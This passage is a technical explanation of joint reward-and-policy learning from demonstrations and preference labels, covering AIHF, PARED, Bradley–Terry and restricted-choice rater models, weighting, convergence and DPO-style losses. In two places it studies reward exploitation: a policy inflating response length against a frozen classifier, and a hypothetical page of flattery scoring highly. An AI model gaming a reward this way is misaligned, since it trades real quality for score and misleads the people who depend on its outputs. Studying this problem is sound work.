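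Reinforcement learning on the reward helped more. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model won 79.0 per cent of decided comparisons with its original version after SFT, and 85.8 per cent after SFT followed by PARED. With only 500 demonstrations, the figures were 57.9 and 65.5 per cent. Optimizing the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores directly, without learning from demonstrations how to weigh them, reached only 73.8 per cent when it started from the SFT model trained on more demonstrations. On a Gemma model, PARED raised the win rate after SFT from 50.1 to 61.8 per cent, but optimizing the average directly reached 75.9 per cent. A single language model judged all these comparisons, and none of the demonstrations came from people.

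PARED also shows that a policy can learn to exploit the reward when the samples in the reward's training data are outdated. In the main experiments, Wiliński and colleagues kept refitting the classifier to the policy's recent responses. When they froze it before reinforcement learning, the Qwen model that had gone through SFT learned to exploit the reward by writing longer responses. Its average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and the frozen classifier rated its responses as more typical of the demonstrator than the demonstrations. The win rate fell to 58.1 per cent, well below SFT alone. With refitting, responses stayed near 648 tokens. When the researchers removed length from the features, the frozen and refitted rewards performed almost equally well, at 83.7 and 84.6 per cent.

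## The likelihood of a preference pair

A candidate reward also assigns a probability to each preference label. Under the shared-reward assumption, this is the Bradley–Terry probability, σ( r(x,y) − r(x,y′) ). One way to justify this formula is to assume that raters perceive rewards with random error. Li and colleagues instead derive it for AIHF from the soft-optimal policy, so that demonstrators and raters follow the same rule. However, their derivation gives this formula only if the reference model assigns both responses the same probability.

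### Raters who perceive reward with noise

Zeng and colleagues present the noise argument as a "random utility" model, a standard tool for studying discrete choices. The rater perceives the reward r(x,y) plus a random error ε(y), drawn separately for each response, and picks the response with the higher perceived reward. The errors follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below t is exp(−e^(−t)).

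Write a and b for the true rewards of y and y′. The rater prefers y if its perceived reward is some value t and that of y′ is lower. Adding up over all values of t gives

P(y preferred) = ∫ e^(−(t−a)) · exp(−e^(−(t−a))) · exp(−e^(−(t−b))) dt.

The first two factors are the density of the perceived reward of y at t, and the third is the probability that the perceived reward of y′ is below t. Substituting s = e^(−t) turns this into

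∫ e^a · exp( −s(e^a + e^b) ) ds = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = σ(a − b),

with s running from zero to infinity. This is the Bradley–Terry model. In the running example, a rater prefers C (the apology with a reason and a date) to A (the brush-off) with probability σ(2 − 0) = 0.881. Multiplying the noise by β would change the formula to σ((a − b)/β).

### Cutting a choice among all responses down to two

Li and colleagues start from a person who chooses among all possible responses with the soft-optimal probabilities πᵣ(y|x). They then ask what this person would do if only y and y′ were available. Their answer relies on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the property that the ratio between the probabilities of two options doesn't depend on which other options are available. The two probabilities therefore keep their ratio and only need rescaling to add to one:

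P(y preferred) = πᵣ(y|x) / ( πᵣ(y|x) + πᵣ(y′|x) ).

Inserting the formula for πᵣ gives

P(y preferred) = σ( (r(x,y) − r(x,y′))/β + log( π0(y|x)/π0(y′|x) ) ).

This is the restricted-choice formula. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, it contains the log-ratio of the reference probabilities. With β = 1, the two formulas agree only if π0 gives both responses the same probability. The table compares them on the running example and on another pair whose better response is less likely under the reference model.

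| Comparison (β = 1) | Reward gap | Reference probabilities | Bradley–Terry | Restricted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C over A | 2 | 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.747 |
| C over B | 1 | 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.731 | 0.644 |
| B over A | 1 | 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.620 |
| Separate pair | 1 | 0.02 and 0.08 | 0.731 | 0.405 |

In the last row, the formulas differ on which response the rater will usually choose. The better response has a reward advantage of 1, but the worse one is four times as likely under the reference model, which gives it a log-probability advantage of log 4, or about 1.386. In general, the restricted-choice rater favours the worse response whenever that response's log-probability advantage under the reference model exceeds the reward gap divided by β.

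Both formulas are easy to compute. The partition function Z(x) appears in πᵣ(y|x) and in πᵣ(y′|x), so it cancels from their ratio. The gradient of the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood for one labelled pair is

(1 − σ( r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) )) · ( ∇r(x,y⁺) − ∇r(x,y⁻) ),

which needs no samples from the policy, unlike the gradient for a demonstration. Both responses come from the dataset, and the update shrinks as the reward comes to predict the label confidently. Including the reference would add little cost, because the log-probabilities of the two responses under π0 stay fixed and developers could compute them once before training. Convenience is therefore not a strong reason to leave it out.

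### Near-duplicate responses

The independence of irrelevant alternatives fails when some options are almost copies of each other. Suppose a person choosing between A and C picks A 12 per cent of the time and C 88 per cent, and is then also offered C′, which differs from C only in opening with "Hello Professor" instead of "Dear Professor". Someone who wanted A, the brush-off, has no reason to switch, so A should keep its 12 per cent, with C and C′ splitting the rest equally. But the ratio of C to A would then fall from 7.4 to 3.7, and the property requires it to stay the same. If C′ has the same reward as C and every option has equal reference probability, the softmax rule gives A only 6 per cent and C and C′ 47 per cent each.

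A suitable reference model can correct the probabilities when all three options are available. If π0 gives A a probability of 0.5 and C and C′ 0.25 each, the soft-optimal policy again chooses A 12 per cent of the time. However, the problem returns when the choice is only between A and C. The restricted-choice formula still gives C a reference probability of 0.25, so it predicts that a rater will prefer C only 79 per cent of the time. The prediction is lower because C shares its reference probability with C′, a paraphrase that the rater never sees.

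This matters for text because nearly every answer has many paraphrases, and longer answers have more of them. Suppose two answers are equally good but one has 50 more tokens, each with a probability of one half under the reference model. The restricted-choice formula then gives the shorter answer odds of 2^50 to one, or about 10^15 to one. The longer answer's reward would have to be about 35β higher to make the odds even.

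Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*. They trained language models on sentences from the One Billion Word Benchmark and used them as synthetic raters. Each rater chose between two sentences in proportion to the probabilities its model gave them, as the restricted-choice formula predicts when rewards are equal. A model trained on sentences under 50 tokens chose a sentence of at most 20 tokens over one of at least 30 in 99 per cent of cases. A model trained only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens would almost never generate a short sentence, but as a rater it still chose the short one 97 per cent of the time.

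Dumoulin and colleagues call this unrealistic, since a rater should not prefer short text merely because there are fewer possible short texts. They suggest dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens, which reduced the preference for short sentences from 99 to 36 per cent for the first synthetic rater and from 97 to 5 per cent for the second. But this division does not follow from the soft-optimal policy, which uses the probability of the whole response.

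### Do raters favour likely text?

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater responds only to the reward. Under the restricted-choice formula, the rater also gives each response a bonus equal to its log-probability under the reference model. Both models allow for noise in the rater's perception. If a person perceives r(x,y)/β + log π0(y|x) plus Gumbel noise and picks the highest value among all responses, their choices follow exactly the soft-optimal policy. The models differ in whether the bonus for likely text still applies when a person is judging text instead of writing it.

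The same person could plausibly produce both demonstrations and preference pairs using one choice rule, even though the reference model appears only in the likelihood of the demonstrations. Suppose a writer thinks of many drafts, each of which comes to mind with probability π0(y|x), and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r(x,y)/β). As the number of drafts grows, the distribution of the writer's choice approaches the soft-optimal policy. The reference model here describes which answers come to mind, not what the writer likes. A rater who sees one copy of each of two responses doesn't have to think of either, so under the same rule the rater prefers y with probability σ( (r(x,y) − r(x,y′))/β ), with no reference term.

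Dumoulin and colleagues interpret the Bradley–Terry model in a related way when the trained policy is proportional to π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). They suggest that raters might express only relative improvements, after correcting for the base fluency of the text. The reference model π0 would then account for fluency, and the reward r for those improvements.

At full strength, the restricted-choice formula implies an overwhelming preference for short responses, which real raters do not show. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a weak positive relationship between a response's length and its chance of being chosen. In *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, human annotators tended slightly to favour the longer response when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large.

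Raters may still prefer familiar wording when lengths are similar. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a "typicality bias", in which annotators systematically prefer familiar text to novel text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research that attributes part of the loss of variety in aligned models' writing to this bias. It also cites evidence that generated text is worse when its likelihood is very high or very low. A bonus that keeps rising with log-probability would therefore be a poor measure of quality, even if some familiarity helps.

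Reward models show similar tendencies. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared the scores ten reward models gave single tokens with how common the words are in English. More common words scored higher in all ten models on one prompt, in eight on a second and in seven on a third. The paper suggests that this may come from the pretrained models the reward models started from. *One Bias After Another* (2026) looked for correlations between reward scores and how strongly a response resembles one model's style, measured by its likelihood under that model relative to a panel of models. It reported evidence of such correlations for the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Both results suggest that a fitted reward can contain a preference for likely text, though neither shows what human raters want.

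Preference labels alone cannot show whether raters follow the restricted-choice or the Bradley–Terry model, because a restricted-choice rater with reward r behaves exactly like a Bradley–Terry rater with reward r/β + log π0. Demonstrations could in principle distinguish the two. In the running example, demonstrators produce C about three times as often as A. Restricted-choice raters would prefer C to A by the same three to one, while Bradley–Terry raters would prefer it by more than seven to one. With real text, the same response seldom appears often enough to make this comparison directly.

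### What the wrong formula does to the policy

Dumoulin and colleagues prove that if raters prefer each response in proportion to its probability under some distribution p*, and they compare every possible pair, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward is log p* plus a constant. If the raters follow the restricted-choice formula, p* is the soft-optimal policy, so the fitted reward equals r/β + log π0 plus a constant, where log π0 is the extra term from the reference model.

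Training a policy on this reward with the usual KL penalty counts the reference model twice. With β = 1, the resulting policy is proportional to π0(y|x)² · exp(r(x,y)). In the running example, A, B and C get probabilities of 0.32, 0.31 and 0.37, instead of the correct 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Dumoulin and colleagues derive the general form of this product, π0 · (p*)^(1/β), for a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons. Their simulations on a one-dimensional distribution matched this form at β = 1, 4 and 16.

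The opposite mistake removes the reference model from the policy. If raters follow Bradley–Terry but the developer fits the restricted-choice formula, the fitted reward at β = 1 is r − log π0 plus a constant. Multiplying by π0 in the soft-optimal policy cancels the log π0 term and leaves a policy proportional to exp(r(x,y)). A, B and C then get probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. This does little harm with three sensible responses, but over all possible strings the policy would lose the reference model's protection against gibberish.

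### The claim of internal consistency

Li and colleagues say that they chose the comparison likelihood "to ensure internal model consistency" with the reward and policy used elsewhere in AIHF. Their derivation begins with a prior distribution over whole responses, which they denote with a different symbol from the policy's reference model, π0. They then make this prior uniform, which removes the log-ratio and gives the Bradley–Terry loss. But the demonstration likelihood keeps π0, which in their larger experiments is a fine-tuned language model and far from uniform. Zeng and colleagues repeat the derivation using the same symbol for both and note that a uniform reference gives the Bradley–Terry model. They then combine that model with a demonstration term whose reference need not be uniform.

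The two terms of AIHF therefore share a reward but use different choice rules. Making both references uniform would give them the same rule, but the KL penalty would then only encourage varied responses and would no longer keep the policy close to a pretrained model. Both terms do use a uniform reference in the small examples that Li and colleagues analyse by hand, so the choice rules match there but not in the language-model experiments.

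This weakens the argument for the comparison term more than it weakens the term itself. A joint likelihood may use one rule for demonstrators and another for raters, as it does under the shared-reward assumption, and the account of a writer choosing among drafts gives a reason for this particular combination. But Li and colleagues can no longer claim that the Bradley–Terry term follows from the policy model, because it is an additional assumption about raters.

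If this assumption is wrong and raters follow the restricted-choice formula, the two datasets will imply different rewards. In the running example with β = 1, the demonstrations imply that C's reward is 2 higher than A's, while a Bradley–Terry fit to the labels gives a difference of 1.08. For the separate pair in the table, the demonstrations imply a difference of +1 and the labels imply −0.39. A joint fit would fall between these values, depending on the weight of each term, and more data would not remove the error.

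### Where 1/β appears

The restricted-choice formula divides the reward difference by β, but only some of the equations in the AIHF paper include this factor of 1/β. Li and colleagues include it when they describe reward modelling in the standard pipeline and when they analyse small examples in the appendix. They omit it from their opening statement of the Bradley–Terry model and from the comparison term of AIHF. They derive the comparison likelihood from a soft-optimal distribution that contains the reward divided by β, but the resulting likelihood contains the reward alone. The gradient of the demonstration likelihood also lacks 1/β in the main text, although the proof in the appendix ends with an expression that includes it. All these equations agree if β = 1.

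For demonstrations, leaving out the factor only changes the weight on their term. The factor multiplies the whole gradient, so leaving it out is the same as multiplying that weight by β. With β = 0.1, a stated weight of 1 is really 0.1.

For comparisons, β divides the reward gap inside the logistic function, so changing β also changes the assumed noise in the raters' choices. With a reward gap of 2, the probability of preferring the higher-reward response is 0.881 without this division. Dividing by β = 0.5 raises it to 0.982, and dividing by β = 0.1 raises it to almost 1.

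The factor 1/β also determines whether β affects the policy in the sequential pipeline. Suppose a developer fits an unrestricted reward with 1/β in the comparison loss, then trains the policy with a KL penalty of the same weight β. Halving β halves the fitted reward, but the soft-optimal policy depends only on the reward divided by β, so the policy stays the same. In the running example, C would have a probability of 0.53 at every β. Without 1/β in the comparison loss, the fitted reward doesn't depend on β, so C's probability rises as β falls, and developers can use β to control how far the policy moves from the reference.

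In the joint objective, β just sets the scale of the reward if both likelihoods include the factor 1/β. If the likelihood of the comparisons omits it, the choice of β becomes a substantive assumption about how the demonstrators' temperature relates to the raters' noise.

### What the labels leave undetermined

Like the demonstration likelihood, the comparison likelihood depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so combining the two still determines the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C fit exactly as well as 10, 11 and 12. Both give the same soft-optimal policy, so the missing constant does no harm in training. But these data give no basis for comparing scores across prompts, so a response that scores 5 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 3 on another.

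Li et al. and Zeng et al. remove this freedom by fixing the reward of one response, and state that the best-fitting reward is then unique. With comparison data, uniqueness also requires enough comparisons to connect the responses. If raters only compare A with B, the labels contain no information about C. If C wins every comparison, the likelihood keeps rising as C's reward grows, so no finite value is best. An unrestricted reward always has this problem when a prompt has only one labelled pair. Sensible scores then depend on how the network generalizes between prompts and on when training stops.

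Demonstrations can fill some of these gaps, because the likelihood of a demonstration depends on the reward of every possible response. In the running example, a large set of demonstrations would determine how C compares with A and B even if no rater had seen C. This is an advantage of fitting both datasets together, though it relies on the reference model being right.

### Raters who disagree with each other

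Both formulas give each response a single score and make the preference depend on the difference between scores. Pooled labels from several people may not fit any such scores. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which three raters rank three responses, from best to worst, as (y₃, y₁, y₂), (y₂, y₃, y₁) and (y₁, y₂, y₃). Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three raters prefer y₁ to y₂, two prefer y₂ to y₃, and two prefer y₃ to y₁. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are all equal and predict an even split on every pair.

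Dumoulin and colleagues show that pooling raters' labels can also produce a policy that nobody wants. In a simulation, one rater likes iced coffee and another likes hot coffee, and the dataset doesn't record who supplied each label. A model fitted as if there were only one rater learns to serve lukewarm coffee. They found the same pattern with language models when they mixed labels from two synthetic raters, one who liked short sentences and one who liked long sentences. The trained model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either rater's own model did. When the labels instead came from a single rater who liked both short and long sentences, the trained model wrote both.

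Pooling demonstrations has a different effect from pooling preference labels. If each coffee drinker demonstrated a good cup, the dataset would contain iced and hot coffee but no lukewarm coffee, and the demonstration likelihood would favour a policy that serves both iced and hot. The joint objective would then have to fit one reward to demonstrations that favour iced and hot coffee and labels that favour lukewarm coffee, even though each person's demonstrations and preferences agree.

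## The joint objective and the algorithm that optimizes it

Each candidate reward now has two scores: the log-likelihood of the demonstrations and the log-likelihood of the preference labels. AIHF adds them, with a weight w₁ on the first, and looks for the reward with the highest total. As with demonstrations alone, this is a bilevel problem:

- Upper level: choose the reward parameters θ to maximize L(θ) = w₁ · [ average of log π_θ(y|x) over demonstrations ] + [ average of log σ( r(x,y⁺;θ) − r(x,y⁻;θ) ) over preference pairs ].
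- Lower level: find π_θ, the soft-optimal policy for the reward r(x,y;θ).

The upper level can change only the reward. SFT adjusts the policy directly to make the demonstrations likely, whereas AIHF has to find a single reward that makes them likely and also predicts the preference labels. *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the AIHF paper, presents this joint objective as one case of a template in which other measures of fit could replace either the demonstration term or the preference term.

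### The weight on the demonstrations

The shared-reward assumption leaves no freedom in choosing w₁. If all the examples are independent given the reward, the joint log-likelihood of N_D demonstrations and N_P pairs is

N_D · [ average over demonstrations ] + N_P · [ average over pairs ].

Dividing the objective by N_P does not change which θ maximizes it, so the weight in L(θ) should be N_D/N_P. The larger AIHF experiments have roughly 208,000 demonstrations and 61,100 pairs, which would give a weight of about 3.4.

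Li and colleagues describe the weight w₁ as "reflecting the relative size" of the two datasets, and they use the actual counts in small examples worked by hand. But their general formulation averages each dataset and lets w₁ be chosen freely. Zeng and colleagues put a "tuneable" coefficient on each term, which gives the same freedom because only the ratio of the two coefficients affects which reward is best. Li and colleagues tested the direct form of the objective, which trains only the language model, with values of w₁ from 0.01 to 0.0001 and compared the results on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The ratio of the counts is between 340 and 34,000 times larger than these values.

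Small values of w₁ may be preferable because the demonstrations could otherwise easily swamp the preference labels. The log-probability of a demonstration is a sum over all its tokens, often hundreds of them, while a preference label carries at most one bit. This imbalance is correct if each demonstration really is a draw from the soft-optimal policy, because a long response then contains far more evidence than a label does. But it is reasonable to doubt that assumption, and so to shrink w₁, because much of what distinguishes one written answer from another has little to do with quality.

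Even if the shared-reward assumption holds, tuning the weight can waste information when data is limited. With unlimited data, any positive w₁ leads to the true reward, because the true reward maximizes both terms. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference model gives them equal probability, and β = 1. A demonstration and a label are then equally informative, since each picks the better response with the same probability. With 340 demonstrations and 100 labels, a weight of 3.4 makes the estimate of that probability as precise as 440 observations would. At w₁ = 1 the precision drops to that of 309 observations, and at w₁ = 0.01 to that of 102, barely more than the 100 labels would give alone.

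If the assumption fails, different rewards fit the two datasets best, and w₁ sets the trade-off between them. A developer who picks w₁ by benchmark score is using the benchmark as a third source of supervision. The fitted reward is no longer the one that best explains what writers and raters did, and the statistical case for maximum likelihood doesn't carry over to it. The Open LLM Leaderboard is also an odd choice for setting this trade-off, since it mostly tests knowledge and reasoning. If the developer also reports final results on the same benchmark, the best of several values of w₁ will look somewhat better than it is, unless the competing methods were tuned over as many settings.

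The effective value of w₁ can also differ from the stated one, as it does when the demonstration gradient lacks its factor of 1/β. The two also differ in the early version of the paper because its gradient formula averages over a batch of demonstrations but sums over a batch of pairs. This is probably a slip, but if someone implemented the formula literally, doubling the number of pairs in a batch would halve the relative influence of the demonstrations.

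### One round of Algorithm 1

Solving the lower level completely for every small change in θ would be far too slow, so Li and colleagues alternate between the levels, a common approach to bilevel problems. Their Algorithm 1 repeats the following steps.

1. Hold the reward fixed and improve the policy on it by reinforcement learning, for example with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy.
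2. Draw a demonstration (x, y) from the dataset, and let the improved policy write its own response ỹ to the same prompt.
3. Draw a preference pair from the other dataset.
4. Compute the combined gradient, g = w₁ · [ ∇r(x,y) − ∇r(x,ỹ) ] + ∇ log σ( r(x′,y⁺) − r(x′,y⁻) ), where x′ is the prompt of the preference pair.
5. Move the reward parameters a small step in the direction of g.

In practice, the algorithm draws samples in batches. Practitioners can choose how long to spend on the first step. In simulations of walking robots, Li and colleagues ran 5,000 steps of policy optimization per round, so a run of two to three million steps contained only 400 to 600 rounds.

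In one update on the running example, the rewards of A (the brush-off), B (the bare apology) and C (the apology with a reason and a date) are 0, 1 and 2, and both β and w₁ are 1. The demonstration is C, and the preference label records that a rater preferred C to A. Averaged over the policy's possible responses, the demonstration contributes the gradient (−0.179, −0.292, +0.471). The reward already gives the label a probability of 0.881, so the label contributes only (−0.119, 0, +0.119), where 0.119 is 1 − 0.881. The two contributions sum to (−0.298, −0.292, +0.590).

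A single run of the algorithm would use one of three possible updates instead of this average, depending on which response the policy sampled.

| Response the policy writes | Probability | Gradient for A | Gradient for B | Gradient for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, brush-off | 0.179 | −1.119 | 0 | +1.119 |
| B, bare apology | 0.292 | −0.119 | −1 | +1.119 |
| C, apology, reason and date | 0.529 | −0.119 | 0 | +0.119 |
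| Average | | −0.298 | −0.292 | +0.590 |

Adding the average gradient to the rewards gives −0.30, 0.71 and 2.59. The soft-optimal probability of C rises from 0.53 to 0.73, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers C to A rises from 0.88 to 0.95. The objective for these two examples improves from −0.76 to −0.37. This step moves the rewards away from their true values of 0, 1 and 2. Over many rounds, demonstrations of A and B and labels favouring A would cancel out such steps.

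B is not in the labelled pair, so all of the change in its reward comes from the demonstration. If the rater had preferred A to C, the label's gradient would have been (+0.881, 0, −0.881) and the sum of the two gradients would have been (+0.702, −0.292, −0.410). That one unexpected label would have outweighed the demonstration for A and C.

Zeng and colleagues give a more practical reward step that puts the demonstration term inside a log-sigmoid, as in their algorithm for demonstrations alone. The step is then ordinary reward modelling on a mixture of human and synthetic pairs. This is easy to add to existing code, but it changes the gradient. If the policy writes the brush-off, the demonstration part of the update changes the rewards of A and C by 0.119 instead of 1. With demonstrations alone, this loss shrinks reward differences, but in the joint version the human pairs at least counteract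 the shrinking.

### A reward that keeps changing

The reward model in RLHF stays frozen during reinforcement learning, so no update can correct it if the policy finds a response that scores well for a bad reason. Suppose the student's prompt has a fourth possible response, D, a page of flattery that appears in no preference pair. The reference model gives D a probability of 1 per cent, but the reward model generalizes badly and gives it a reward of 6. The soft-optimal policy at β = 1 then produces D 59 per cent of the time.

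Under AIHF, the policy would produce D in 59 per cent of step 2 draws. If demonstrators never write D, the demonstration term lowers its reward by an average of 0.59 per update, with a step size of one and w₁ = 1, until the policy stops producing it. The preference term can't do this, because its two responses come from a fixed dataset. This correction seems to be the best practical argument for the joint algorithm over RLHF, but it depends heavily on w₁. At w₁ = 0.001, the correction would initially be a thousand times slower.

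Setting w₁ to zero removes the correction and the only upper-level term that contains the policy. The best reward then depends only on the preference pairs, and it makes no difference whether the policy learns alongside the reward or afterwards. The method reduces to the second and third stages of the sequential pipeline, where demonstrations can influence the result only through π0.

Li and colleagues call AIHF a single-stage approach. That is accurate for their robot simulations, which began from a random policy. Their language-model runs began from models already trained with SFT, so in those runs AIHF merged reward modelling with reinforcement learning but did not replace the initial SFT stage.

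### What the convergence theorem guarantees

*Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the paper, includes a finite-time guarantee, which is a bound that holds after a given number of rounds and not just in the limit. This guarantee, Theorem 4.1, requires two assumptions. The first is ergodicity, which means that whatever the policy, the sequence of states it visits settles quickly into a long-run pattern that does not depend on the starting state. The second is that the reward network's gradient stays bounded and changes smoothly as the parameters change.

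Under these assumptions, the expected squared gradient of L(θ), averaged over K rounds, is at most a constant times K^(−1/2). Making the bound ten times smaller therefore takes a hundred times as many rounds. As with RFT, this guarantees only a stationary point, not the best reward.

When the rewards are a plain table, the comparison likelihood is concave because its matrix of second derivatives is negative semidefinite everywhere. Every stationary point is therefore a global maximum, though there may be many of them. Li and colleagues understate this result in the early version, where they remark that a stationary point need not be a global optimum because the matrix is only negative semidefinite. The demonstration likelihood is also concave in the rewards, and so is the weighted sum of the two likelihoods. The concavity disappears when a neural network computes the rewards, because the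 rewards are not linear in its weights.

The theorem applies less directly to language models than to robots. If each token is a step, a response only gets longer and never returns to an earlier state, so the usual description of a system settling into a long-run pattern doesn't fit. Most of the derivations here avoid this problem by treating the whole response as a single action. But the constants in the proof grow with the square root of the product of the number of states and the number of actions. For one prompt and the roughly 10^51 possible responses of ten tokens, this factor is about 3 × 10^25, and K would have to reach about 10^51 to offset it. The algorithm may well converge much sooner, but this bound doesn't show that it will.

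Like the proof for RFT, this one assumes an exact policy update in every round, and the 7-billion-parameter experiments were some way from that.

### Memory, computation and online DPO

AIHF needs more memory than RLHF because it keeps training the reward model while it trains the policy. PPO adds a critic, a network that predicts the reward the rest of a response will earn. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model. Training a policy, a critic and a reward model of that size would take 336 GB, and a frozen reference model would take another 14 GB, not counting intermediate results. Li and colleagues could not fit PPO on their eight A100 graphics processors, which had 40 GB each, or 320 GB in all.

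They replaced it with an online form of direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss that trains a policy on preference pairs without a critic. The policy update then has three steps:

1. The current policy writes several responses to a prompt.
2. The current reward model scores them, and the scores determine which response in a pair counts as preferred.
3. The DPO loss trains the policy on these new pairs.

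AIHF does not prescribe how to improve the policy, so the substitution fits the algorithm, but it can change what the policy learns. If the higher-scoring response always counts as preferred, the pairs record the order of the rewards but not the distances between them. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 would produce the same pairs as rewards of 0, 10 and 20, although the soft-optimal policy at β = 1 gives C a probability of 0.53 in the first case and almost 1 in the second. Sampling the winner with its Bradley–Terry probability would preserve the distances. Otherwise, the policy's responses in the demonstration gradient come from a distribution other than the soft-optimal one, which biases the gradient.

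Computation is harder to compare. In the early version, Li and colleagues say AIHF requires computation comparable to the sequential pipeline, and sometimes less, because it needed fewer policy optimization steps to reach similar performance. Counting only those steps leaves out the repeated reward updates and the responses the policy has to generate for them. A single pass over 208,000 demonstrations requires generating 208,000 responses, which is slow. RLHF also generates text during reinforcement learning, but it trains its reward model only once and needs no new responses from the policy to do so. The later acknowledgement that joint training may need substantially more computation seems the safer guide for large models.

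## Joint losses that train only the language model

AIHF trains a reward model and a policy together, and every update of the reward model needs newly generated text from the policy. Li and colleagues also describe a version that uses less compute and trains only the language model, on fixed data. It relies on the substitution that Rafailov and colleagues introduced with DPO in 2023.

### Solving for the reward

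The soft-optimal formula turns a reward into a policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging turns the policy back into a reward:

r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x) / π0(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right is the implicit reward of π. In the running example, the true rewards of A (the brush-off), B (the bare apology) and C (the apology with a reason and a date) are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the implicit rewards of the soft-optimal policy are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Each is lower than the true reward by log Z = 1.03. But the differences between rewards are correct, and both likelihoods depend only on those differences.

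In the comparison likelihood, β log Z(x) is the same for both responses and cancels. The demonstration likelihood is log πᵣ(y|x), and πᵣ is now the language model itself. The joint objective becomes

L(π) = w₁ · [ average of log π(y|x) over demonstrations ] + [ average of log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x)/π0(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x)/π0(y⁻|x) ) ) over preference pairs ].

The first average is the negative SFT loss, and the second is the negative DPO loss. Li and colleagues call this direct form of the joint objective Direct AIHF. It needs no estimate of Z(x) and no samples, because the language model's probabilities already sum to one.

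The temperature β and the reference model π0 appear in the DPO term only because of the assumptions about raters in the comparison likelihood. If that likelihood divided the reward gap by β, β would cancel. If it used the restricted-choice formula, in which raters also favour text that is likely under the reference model, π0 would cancel as well, leaving log σ( log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) ).

### When the sum is a joint likelihood

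Neither β nor π0 appears in the SFT term, so it is easy to forget that this term also depends on them. Suppose the demonstrators have their own baseline πd and temperature βd. The probability of a demonstration is then proportional to

πd(y|x) · ( π(y|x)/π0(y|x) )^(β/βd).

This expression reduces to π(y|x) if πd = π0 and βd = β. Otherwise it needs its own partition function, which again requires a sum over all responses. If the demonstrators in the running example had a temperature of 0.5, they would write C 80 per cent of the time. SFT would fit that frequency, and the DPO term with β = 1 would convert it to rewards of 0, 2 and 4, while the labels would still imply rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

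A mismatch of this kind is likely when π0 has already been through SFT on the same demonstrations, as it had in the larger AIHF experiments. If that SFT succeeded, the demonstrations resemble samples from π0. The demonstration likelihood is then highest when the policy stays at π0, which corresponds to an equal reward for every response. In practice, the SFT term then mostly holds the model near π0 while the preference pairs move it.

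The language model must also be able to represent the soft-optimal policy for every reward under consideration, and no other policies. The earlier example of a reward that depends only on whether a response apologizes violates this condition, because an unrestricted language model can also favour C over B. Finally, w₁ must equal the ratio of the dataset sizes.

Li and colleagues describe moving to the direct form as relaxing the constraint that the policy be optimal for some reward. With unrestricted rewards, this changes very little, because any policy that gives nonzero probability to the same responses as π0 is optimal for its own implicit reward. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which it does matter. The reference model gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of one half each and y₃ zero, and the only label prefers y₁ to y₂. The DPO loss is lowest whenever y₂ has zero probability, however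 the rest is divided between y₁ and y₃, whereas RLHF can never produce y₃.

The example depends on y₃ having exactly zero reference probability, which a language model with a softmax output never assigns. If y₃ has a small positive probability, the explicit method can also make it common, because no label limits its reward and a high enough reward outweighs the low reference probability. The problem is then missing data about y₃. Demonstrations of y₁ solve it in either form, because log π(y₁|x) is highest when y₁ has all the probability.

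### The same loss from pessimism

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive the sum of a DPO loss and an SFT loss with no model of a demonstrator. They want to protect the policy from rewards that are too high for responses the preference data barely covers. They choose the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible reward, which means maximizing over π the minimum over r of

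η · [ expected r under π − expected r under π_base − β · KL(π ‖ π0) ] + L_RM(r).

Here π_base is a baseline policy, η is a positive weight, and L_RM is the usual reward-model loss on the labels. The minimization favors rewards under which the policy scores poorly relative to the baseline, while L_RM penalizes rewards that contradict the labels. L_RM does not penalize lowering the reward of a response that no label bears on.

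Under conditions on the set of rewards, the maximum and minimum can trade places. For a fixed reward, the best policy is πᵣ, and its expected reward minus the KL penalty equals β log Z(x). This leaves the minimum over r of

η · [ average of β log Z(x) − r(x,y) over baseline responses ] + L_RM(r).

The DPO substitution makes β log Z(x) − r(x,y) equal to −β log πᵣ(y|x) plus a term that does not depend on r. The objective is therefore ηβ times the SFT loss on baseline responses, plus the DPO loss. Liu and colleagues call this Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). Li and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both note that the direct form has the same formula as RPO.

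The two derivations interpret the imitated responses differently. RPO only requires that the preference data cover the baseline well, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the baseline could even be the initial model. Sampling "demonstrations" from π0 therefore makes sense as a safeguard in RPO, but under the demonstrator model those samples would again be evidence for a flat reward.

In their experiments, Liu and colleagues imitated the preferred responses from the preference pairs, which are poor substitutes for draws from the soft-optimal policy. If both responses in each pair come from π0 and raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, the winners in the running example would be 35 per cent A, 34 per cent B and 30 per cent C, while true demonstrations would be 18, 29 and 53 per cent. A still wins often because many pairs contain nothing better. Treating the winners as demonstrations would put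 C's reward 0.76 above A's, when the true gap is 2. Each winner also enters the loss twice, which breaks the independence assumption.

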